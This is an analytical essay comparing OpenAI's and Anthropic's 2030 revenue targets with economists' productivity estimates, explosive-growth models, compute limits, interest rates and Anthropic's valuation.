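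## How do the targets compare with economists' productivity estimates?

Most economists who study AI and growth estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. For a given amount of lab revenue, the economy gains more when AI costs less relative to human pay. Each revenue target therefore implies a productivity forecast, which we can compare with economists' published forecasts.

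### How automated tasks become growth

Most estimates rest on a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task accounts for 1% of an economy's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources, because the workers and machines no longer needed for the task can do something else. Economists add up these savings across every task that AI affects to get the total gain. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting".

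The best-known example is Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Its calculation comes down to four numbers:

**TFP gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of that worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs**

A task is exposed if AI could do most of it. Acemoglu estimated that exposed tasks account for 19.9% of US GDP, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each task a language model could perform.

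But a firm will only use AI where it is cheaper than the alternative. Svanberg and colleagues found that, at current costs, US firms would benefit from automating only 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Multiplying that 23% by the exposed share of GDP leaves 4.6% of GDP.

Acemoglu estimated the labour cost saving at 27% by averaging the results of two experiments, one on customer service and one on professional writing. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15%. A 15% saving on 4.6% of GDP is 0.7% of GDP.

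That is the gain over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, distinguishes it from a gain of 0.7 points a year, which it calls plausible. Acemoglu thought even 0.7% over ten years might be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context. Allowing for this reduced his estimate to less than 0.55%.

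### The same formula with other inputs

Productivity estimates made with Acemoglu's framework depend almost entirely on the inputs. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used the framework for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, also used it and got an estimate nearly ten times Acemoglu's.

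| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed | 19.9% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 23%, rising later | 50% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | Not stated | 57% |
| TFP gain | 0.7% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035 | 6.8% over ten years |

Arnon and Acemoglu started from the same ratings but interpreted them differently. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, which put all of these tasks below the cut-off. Arnon used the original definition and included them. Including them accounts for most of the difference between 20% and 40%.

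Arnon also added an adoption curve based on computers, the internet and cloud services. The yearly boost starts at 0.01 points in 2025, reaches 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032 and then fades.

Aghion and Bunel mainly object to the 23%. It comes from computer vision alone, and using it for a whole decade assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves calculated that if costs fell by about 22% a year, roughly half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years, and that if costs fell by 50% a year, about 80% would be. The rapid fall in AI prices since then supports this objection. Aghion and Bunel's 60% for exposure is less secure, because it comes from a study that measured the share of tasks, not the share of GDP, and they assumed that the two would be similar. With the lowest and highest plausible values for each input,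 their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much faster consultants, analysts and managers worked with better models and extrapolated the trend. It then put an average productivity boost of 175% into the formula and got a gain of 20% over ten years. But the formula requires a cost saving instead of a productivity boost, and a cost saving can't exceed 100%. A worker who does 2.75 times as much work cuts the labour cost of each task by 64%, and with that input the formula gives about 7%. The paper also doesn't consider which tasks are worth automating.

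Acemoglu's critics also object to what the formula omits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Arnon admits that the Penn Wharton estimate excludes new products, new kinds of work and AI's effect on innovation. By 2050, these omitted effects could easily outweigh the ones included. They matter less for a comparison that ends in 2030, because a new drug or material takes years to get from the laboratory to the market.

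### Other estimates

Aghion and Bunel also based estimates on past technological revolutions. AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade if its effect matched that of digital technology in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matched that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. This approach avoids guessing at tasks and costs, but it assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies and that its period of rapid productivity growth starts now.

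*Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, combines task-level gains with likely adoption rates in a model where industries buy from one another. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. A later review, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), gives 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States and up to 50% less for other G7 countries. The US Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add only 0.1 points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

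Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) draws its estimate from the company's own customers. Researchers had Claude read 100,000 anonymised transcripts and judge how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that it had cut the time by 80%. The researchers weighted the savings by each occupation's share of US wages and assumed that everyone would be using AI this way within ten years. On those assumptions, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or 1.1 points to TFP growth.

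An AI lab has an obvious interest in a high number, and here the lab's own model, Claude, was also assessing its own work. The researchers did test Claude's judgement on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Its estimates correlated at 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The larger problem is that a transcript doesn't show how long the user spent afterwards checking and fixing the result. Controlled trials have usually found savings of between 14% and 56%, and some have found that AI slowed people down.

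Anthropic lowered the estimate in 2026 to account for tasks that Claude failed. AI's estimated contribution to annual labour productivity growth fell to 1.2 percentage points using data from the chat product, and to 1.0 using data from business customers. Both estimates assume that AI doesn't improve, so they could be too low.

Haskel and Corrado cite the highest estimate, a gain in labour productivity of up to 3.5 percentage points a year, from a 2023 study by Chui and colleagues.

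### What economists expect when asked

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked leading economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters to predict the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The median economist expected TFP to grow by 1.2% a year in the five years to 2030, up from 0.97% in 2025, and GDP to grow by 2.5% a year.

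The same economists expected AI to improve a great deal. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, reports that on average they gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI can complete almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. They gave another 14% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. Even then, the median forecast for TFP growth was only 2% a year. When asked why, they most often cited slow adoption, followed by an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity.

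Karger and colleagues also found that most of the spread in respondents' long-run growth forecasts came from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less of it came from different views of how fast AI would improve.

A team at Yale used the survey to build a scenario in which US productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). Moll and Imas are more optimistic in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They suggest GDP growth of 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, though they expect AI's effects to come with "long and variable lags".

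The newest poll is also optimistic but gives no growth rate. In autumn 2026, the Financial Times asked 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, and 54% said many or nearly all G20 countries would see significant productivity gains from AI over the next decade, according to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 69% of chief economists in a September 2026 World Economic Forum survey expected meaningful gains within a year.

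### From revenue back to growth

In the earlier example, OpenAI and Anthropic earn $935 billion from work in 2030. At a capture rate *c*, customers save the difference between human pay and that price:

**saving = 935 × (1/c − 1) billion dollars**

The table compares this with world GDP of $118 trillion and spreads the gain evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030. The two labs earned only about $18 billion in 2025, so nearly all of the gain would fall in those years. Economists' estimates cover all AI, so the last column includes other companies' share, assumed to be 40% of what customers spend.

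| Capture rate | Customers' saving in 2030 | Share of world GDP | Points a year, two labs only | Points a year, all vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $0.9 trillion | 0.8% | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | $2.2 trillion | 1.8% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | $8.4 trillion | 7.1% | 1.4 | 2.4 |

At a capture rate of 0.3, the productivity gain implied by the labs' revenue falls well within the OECD's range. Búsqueda reports that the World Bank expects world productivity to grow by only about 0.8% a year this decade, down from 1.1% in the 2010s. An extra 0.37 points would bring growth back to roughly its 2010s rate. At a capture rate of 0.1, the gain would exceed Aghion and Bunel's highest task-based estimate.

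Each extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth for five years is worth about $590 billion a year by 2030. The next table uses this figure to show what the capture rate would be under each published estimate if the labs still earn $935 billion. It converts labour productivity to TFP by multiplying by 0.6, the ratio in Anthropic's figures, and assumes that AI accounts for the whole rise in TFP growth since 2025 in the surveyed economists' forecasts.

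| Estimate | Horizon | Published gain, points a year | As TFP | Capture rate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| CBO, via Third Way | 10 years | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Arnon | To 2035 | 0.15 on average, about 0.12 in 2026–2030 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | 5 years | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| OECD, *Miracle or Myth?* | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 | 0.25–0.6 | 0.21–0.39 |
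| Yale scenario, via Axios | 5 years | 0.7, labour productivity | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | 10 years | 0.8–1.3, labour productivity | 0.48–0.78 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 10 years | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Anthropic, revised | 10 years | 1.0–1.2, labour productivity | 0.6–0.72 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' rapid scenario | 5 years | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
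| Chui and colleagues, via Haskel and Corrado | 10 years | 3.5, labour productivity | 2.1 | 0.07 |

Most of these rates fall within the range of 0.1 to 0.5 that earlier technologies suggest. An economist could therefore believe the labs' 2030 revenue targets and still forecast TFP growth of only 1.2% a year. The implied gain is modest relative to a world economy of $118 trillion, even though the revenue seems enormous compared with any company's sales today.

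The three lowest estimates are much harder to reconcile with the targets. They need capture rates of 0.57 to 0.69, which means that customers' savings after paying for the AI would be smaller than what they paid. The table understates the problem for Acemoglu's estimate, because the experiments behind the 27% measured the time workers saved without subtracting the price of the AI. Applied to the whole world, the 0.7% gain is worth about $830 billion a year after ten years, which is less than the two labs would be charging by 2030. Acemoglu's estimate therefore implies that the labs will either miss their targets by a wide margin or earn most of the money from something other than replacing human work.

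### What the backward calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the people whose work AI takes over find equally valuable work. At a capture rate of 0.3, AI would replace work worth $3.1 trillion. If half of that labour went unused, the gain would shrink from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.5%, and if 70% went unused it would disappear. This assumes that the chips, electricity and engineers behind the AI would otherwise have produced something else. At a capture rate of 0.1, the gain would still be 3.2% of GDP if half of the displaced labour went unused.

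Besides customers' savings, the economy also gains any profit that labs, cloud companies and chip makers earn above an ordinary return. If a third of the $935 billion were such profit, it would add about 0.3% of GDP. At a capture rate of 1, this profit would be the entire gain.

If world GDP grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, it will reach about $151 trillion by 2030, and the gains will fall to 1.4% of GDP at a capture rate of 0.3 and 5.6% at 0.1. If half of the revenue pays for work that nobody would have hired a person to do, the savings halve. Customers still benefit from that extra work, but by less than a human would have charged for it.

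Most of the published estimates are for the United States or other rich countries, so applying them to the whole world probably overstates the gains. If the world gained half as much as Aghion and Bunel's task-based estimate, the capture rate consistent with the revenue targets would rise from 0.19 to 0.32. Including other vendors' sales would raise it further, to 0.44.

### What happens when firms use AI

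The experiments behind these estimates generally found large gains on individual tasks. In one of the most realistic, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a US customer service company as it gradually gave staff an AI assistant that suggested replies. Productivity rose by 14% in the first month, and the gain settled at around 25% after three months. In other trials summarised by Arnon, programmers using GitHub Copilot worked 56% faster in one and completed 26% more tasks in another, and people using ChatGPT for professional writing were 40% faster. All of these experiments used models far weaker than those on sale in 2026.

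Doing a task faster doesn't guarantee that a firm produces more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Besides writing the code, someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and the slower steps limit how much software is released and used.

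This finding matters for the revenue targets because labs charge for usage. A company that generates nearly three times as much code pays for all of it, even if it releases only 30% more software. Revenue can therefore grow faster than productivity for a while. That probably can't last until 2030, because customers whose bills keep growing faster than their output have good reason to cut back.

Profits show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is limited evidence about productivity, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, in which case productivity rises without raising profits.

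Surveys of adoption show plenty of room for growth. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Each year, that share was growing by about 35% while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was almost tripling, so most of the extra revenue must have come from heavier use rather than new customers. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 survey of US business economists, 15% said their companies used AI widely and 48% said their companies were running pilot projects.

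Individual workers took up AI sooner than their employers did. More than a quarter of US workers were using generative AI at work in late 2024, according to a study by Bick and colleagues that Arnon cites. Earlier workplace technologies reached 40–50% of workers by the end of their first decade, which for generative AI would be 2032. If AI follows the same pattern, the number of users will only about double between late 2024 and 2032, and the rest of the growth will have to come from giving AI more work per person.

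Evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers, and by August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but Karger and colleagues note that it was not strongly linked to firms' adoption of AI. Other factors, such as weak demand for new graduates, may explain part of the decline.

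### A lag or a warning?

Economists have so far struggled to find AI's effect in national statistics, but it would be hard to see even if the labs were on track to meet their targets. At their late-2026 run rates, the two labs earn about $128 billion a year from work. If half of that comes from the United States and the capture rate is 0.3, American customers are saving about $150 billion a year, or 0.5% of US GDP. Nearly all of those savings would have arrived within two years, adding a little over 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Productivity growth ordinarily varies by more than that, so the lack of a clear signal is only weak evidence about whether the labs will reach their 2030 figures.

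At a capture rate of 0.1, the same revenue would save American customers about 1.8% of GDP, which should be much easier to detect. If no such gain appears in the 2026 data, either AI is replacing less human work than we would expect from its price, or customers are losing much of the benefit to checking, rework and unused code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results point at least partly to a bottleneck, because even developers who wrote far more code released only somewhat more software. If the problem were only a lag, the heaviest users of AI should already be producing much more than their rivals. Firms may find ways around the bottleneck, for example by also using AI for testing and design, just as factory owners eventually rearranged their machines to suit electric motors.

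The targets put most of the growth at the end of the decade. The two labs' 2028 figures imply about $330 billion of revenue from work, which at a capture rate of 0.3 would have raised world output by roughly 0.6%. Reaching 1.8% by 2030 would take about 0.6 points a year in 2029 and 2030, equal to the top of the OECD's range. At a capture rate of 0.1, it would take about 2.3 points a year, more than Chui and colleagues' estimate. If the labs are meeting their targets in 2029 and productivity growth still hasn't risen, a lag will no longer be a good explanation, since customers will be paying for the work whether or not it makes them more productive.

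## When would the targets prove far too low?

Most economists' estimates assume that AI makes existing work cheaper while the rest of the economy changes little. The labs could earn several times their 2030 targets if AI took over a large share of all work and the economy began to grow much faster.

Earning $2 trillion a year from work would mean doing 17% of the world's $40 trillion of knowledge work at a capture rate of 0.3, or half of it at 0.1. For $5 trillion, the shares are 42% and 125%. To reach $5 trillion at the lower rate, AI would also have to do physical work, or a great deal of work that nobody does today. Customers would have to hand over this work within about four years, and the labs would need enough computers to do it and enough pricing power to charge for it.

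### How growth could explode

Much of the current debate goes back to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. At that rate the economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

Davidson's first argument is historical. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output. Annual economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to reach 3%. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI that could replace people in both production and research would restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers.

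The argument rests on models of the modern economy as well as ancient data. In these models, each extra machine normally adds less output than the one before, because there are too few workers to run them all. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, that limit disappears, and most of these models predict explosive growth. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, although the survey gave them no information about advanced AI.

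Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ranked tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumed that automation works its way up the ranking. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year. In their two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years or within five, and growth eventually reaches 18% a year:

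**g = (A − δ − ρ) / η**

Here A is the output each dollar of capital produces in a year once machines can do everything, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The term ρ measures people's impatience, and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a much richer future. With A = 0.5, δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.04 and η = 2, growth is 18% a year. If a dollar of capital produced 30 cents a year instead of 50, growth would be 8%. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stopped.

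Wages collapse in both AGI scenarios, because employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Lower wages also reduce what AI vendors can charge, so explosive economic growth alone wouldn't guarantee the labs trillions in revenue.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that connects investment in AI to the wider economy. Investment buys computers and research, which produce AI that can do more tasks. Output rises, and part of it pays for more computers. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of them.

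They put the world's wage bill at about $50 trillion. If the first 30% of tasks to be automated accounted for 30% of pay, AI would be doing $15 trillion worth of work. If its vendors captured 10% to 30% of that value, they would earn $1.5 trillion to $4.5 trillion. On this model, the labs could far exceed their targets well before AI could do every job.

But with its default settings, the model also predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The model assumes that enough computing power can automate any task, and that software can replace people in physical work without robots. It also assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions for society's benefit. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model ignores differences between manual and office work.

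Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with more cautious assumptions: that AI developers can't capture all the benefits of their research, that investors doubt full automation is possible, and that displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth in the model still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia last century. A commenter on *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a LessWrong forum post, objected that GATE effectively has only one consumer product, so AI can't make some products abundant while others stay scarce.

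### Why a few hard tasks could hold back the rest

The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that limit total output "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can do a calculation almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculation to do. Growth accelerates only once machines take over the vast majority of these weak links.

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and none of the steps can be skipped. People do whatever AI can't. The table shows the factor by which the same workers could increase their output if AI sped up some of the work.

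| Share of the hours that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If AI can help with only half the hours of work, doing those hours infinitely fast is hardly better than doing them ten times as fast. Most of the potential gain comes from speeding up the last few hours. Growth could still be rapid for a while despite these weak links, depending on how quickly output rises. A tenfold rise in output would mean growth of 26% a year if it took ten years, but less than 5% a year if it took fifty.

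Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used US data to estimate how long explosive growth might take to arrive. They found that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Even in the extreme case where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes only around 2060, about thirty years too late to affect the labs' 2030 revenue.

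These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Past automation may also be a poor guide to AI that speeds up research in every field at once. Jones doesn't doubt that AI will keep improving very quickly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out, but he expects only a modest boost to growth in the medium term.

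GATE includes weak links too, so it differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly on how quickly they will disappear. In GATE, society can automate the hard tasks by spending enough on computing. Jones and Tonetti base their pace on how long automation has taken in the past. Estimates from RAND, a US research organisation, fall between the two. In its simulations, growth is on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher when AI can replace people completely than when it only assists them. The median difference is 2.6 points, so a minority of simulations with very fast growth pull up the average.

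### Is AI research feeding on itself?

AI could also improve quickly without waiting for a richer economy to buy more computers, if it became good enough at AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating even if labs added no researchers or computers. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

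**r × e × k > 1**

The first, r, is how much algorithms improve in the long run for each 1% increase in research effort. The second, e, is how much research effort increases when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, k, is how much the index rises when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past data that r is about 1 and k is about 6.5, so e has to be more than 0.15, which means each point on the index must make research more than 15% more productive.

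With these values, making algorithms three times as efficient adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, seven points roughly triple it, which is enough to triple the efficiency of algorithms again. If the gain per point is smaller, each round of improvement is weaker than the last, and progress slows unless labs add people or computers.

The best available estimate of the productivity gain per point is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. Reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

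But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

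METR's later estimate that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as before doesn't show whether that progress had become self-amplifying. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. Labs that share improvements could also start self-amplification together, even if none could alone.

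Several things could stop it. Some improvements to algorithms work only in larger models, which need more computing power to train. AI may also find the easy improvements quickly and then run out. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's potential, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Opposition to data centres is growing too, and local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

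Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where it can easily check its own answers, but slowly at most of the work that customers pay for. Research inside the labs could then accelerate for years without bringing in trillions in revenue. If the acceleration also reached law, medicine and management, revenue would rise, and the labs could spend the money on more computers and data.

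### The limit set by computing capacity

New Street's forecast gives a rough idea of how much revenue a given amount of computing can support. The brokerage expects Anthropic's computing capacity to grow from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030, CNA reported. Its revenue forecast of $505 billion works out at about $17 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's run rate in October 2026 was about $16 billion per gigawatt, based on the 5 gigawatts expected by the end of that year. New Street is therefore assuming that revenue per gigawatt will stay roughly the same.

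The table shows what would have to change for Anthropic alone to earn much more.

| Revenue in 2030 | Capacity needed at $17 billion per gigawatt | Revenue needed per gigawatt with 30 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| $505 billion | 30 gigawatts | $17 billion |
| $2 trillion | About 120 gigawatts | $67 billion |
| $5 trillion | About 300 gigawatts | $167 billion |

More capacity would be very hard to get in time. Anthropic has contracts for only 17 of the 30 gigawatts, and New Street values Anthropic's long-term computing agreements at more than $1 trillion. If each additional gigawatt cost an illustrative $50 billion to build, the 90 extra gigawatts needed for $2 trillion in revenue would cost $4.5 trillion. That is close to the low end of what Bain expects the whole industry to spend on data centres by 2030. The 270 extra gigawatts needed for $5 trillion would cost $13.5 trillion.

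Revenue of $2 trillion looks much less extreme for the industry as a whole. The 100 gigawatts that Amodei expects AI companies to have in 2028 would bring in $1.7 trillion at New Street's ratio. Reaching $5 trillion would take about three times the capacity or revenue per gigawatt.

Revenue per gigawatt is the amount of work a gigawatt of computers does times the price of that work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds each year. If the computing needed to run models fell equally fast, a gigawatt could do 81 times as much work after four years. Revenue per gigawatt would then stay at $17 billion if prices fell to 1/81 of their current level. It would reach $67 billion if prices fell only to about a twentieth of their current level, and $167 billion if they fell only to about an eighth.

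The labs could therefore earn trillions from the capacity they already plan to build if prices fell more slowly than costs. But New Street expects computing to cost Anthropic about $314 billion a year by 2030, or $10.5 billion per gigawatt. A lab that earned $67 billion from each gigawatt would be charging more than six times its computing costs. Rivals would undercut it unless they couldn't match its models or computing was too scarce for them to serve its customers.

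### What interest rates imply

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected explosive economic growth soon, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save and may want to borrow, so lenders have to offer savers higher rates. The same would happen if people expected AI to kill everyone, because saving would be pointless.

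A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

**real interest rate = ρ + η × growth**

With Korinek and Suh's values for ρ and η, the real interest rate is 8% when the economy grows by 2% a year and 40% when it grows by 18%. Real rates are usually well below 8%, so the formula predicts their level poorly, but it does show how much they should rise if growth speeds up. No major government pays close to 40% after inflation, so investors can't be confident that explosive growth is about to begin.

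Investors could still think it fairly likely that within ten years everyone will be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. If they saw a 20% chance of this, a ten-year bond would be worth at most 20% less to them, because it would pay off as usual in the other 80% of cases. That would raise its annual yield by only a little over two percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by about seven points.

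Even a rise of two points would be hard to attribute to AI, because government borrowing and central banks also move interest rates. Expectations about AI could also push rates down. A programmer who expects AI to take her job has good reason to save more, even if she thinks the economy will boom. An investor who is sure that markets are wrong may find it hard to profit, because betting against bonds pays off only when other investors change their minds. If the economy has grown enormously by then, the winnings may hardly matter.

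AI investment also looks low compared with GATE's results. In the model's default simulation, the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Allowing for investors' uncertainty and for benefits that AI companies can't capture reduced the ideal amount from 24% of world output to 15%, still far more than anyone was spending. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may instead see a flaw in the model.

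### What Anthropic's valuation implies

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, including stock options. That value rose to about $1.8 trillion by the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers (2026).

Such a price doesn't require any kind of explosion. It is only about three times the revenue New Street expects in 2030, and the brokerage thought the offer price was cautious. But investors may be paying partly for a small chance of something much bigger.

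Suppose Anthropic earned $2 trillion in revenue in 2030, kept a quarter of it as profit, and was worth 20 times that profit. The company would then be worth $10 trillion, and investors who wanted a 15% annual return would pay $5.7 trillion for it at the end of 2026. If revenue were $5 trillion instead, they would pay $14.3 trillion. The table shows how likely each outcome would have to be to justify a price of $1.5 trillion, depending on what the company would be worth if that outcome didn't happen.

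| Anthropic's value without a boom | Implied chance of $2 trillion in revenue | Implied chance of $5 trillion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 19% | 7% |
| $1 trillion | 11% | 4% |
| $1.5 trillion | 0% | 0% |

Investors could therefore have paid this price while giving such a boom anything from no chance to almost a one-in-five chance. The price suggests that they aren't confident of a boom, since they would otherwise have paid several times as much. But they could be confident of one and still not pay that much. If the boom pushed the return they wanted up to 40% a year, the certainty of $2 trillion in revenue would be worth only $2.6 trillion in 2026. They might also expect a government to tax or take over a company that powerful, or expect the gains from AI to go mostly to its users.

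Prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value also changed before the listing, falling from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, after a company briefing on its finances and a one-day drop of 6.4% in the Nasdaq 100 index. If the company was worth $1 trillion without a boom, the implied chance of $2 trillion in revenue fell from 21% to about 5%.

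## Could AI transform the economy while its developers earn little?

AI could transform the economy without making the labs rich. Suppose AI does the work of 100 million people who would have earned $60,000 a year each, or $6 trillion in total. That is 15% of Anthropic's $40 trillion figure for knowledge work. If AI costs $1,000 for a year of one person's work, its sellers earn $100 billion, a capture rate of 1.7%. The other $5.9 trillion, equal to 5% of world output in 2025, goes to customers and the people they share it with.

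In this example, OpenAI and Anthropic would earn less from work than the roughly $128 billion a year they were already earning from it in late 2026, and almost 90% less than the $935 billion in the 2030 example. Anyone who judged AI by the labs' revenue would wrongly conclude that AI had disappointed.

### How far prices are from $1,000

List prices give a rough idea of what a year of AI work costs. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) records every major price change between June and September. The table applies list prices to a hypothetical workload in which, for each hour of human work, an AI agent rereads 20 million tokens it has already processed, reads 400,000 new tokens and writes 100,000. Labs charge much less for reread tokens, which make up 96–99% of what coding agents process. The table also assumes 2,000 hours of work a year and a salary of $60,000.

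| Model family | Cost per year of work, early summer 2026 prices | Cost per year of work, end of September 2026 | Capture rate, end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna (small) | $6,000 | $580 | 1% |
| OpenAI's Sol (mid-sized) | $30,000 | $7,600 | 13% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | $29,000 | $15,200 | 25% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable (large) | $58,000 | $28,000 | 47% |

The actual amount of text varies greatly between jobs, so the differences between models are more reliable than the dollar figures. The savings also depend on how much an agent rereads. Anthropic puts the saving from its newest Fable model at about 25% for typical workloads, about half what the table implies.

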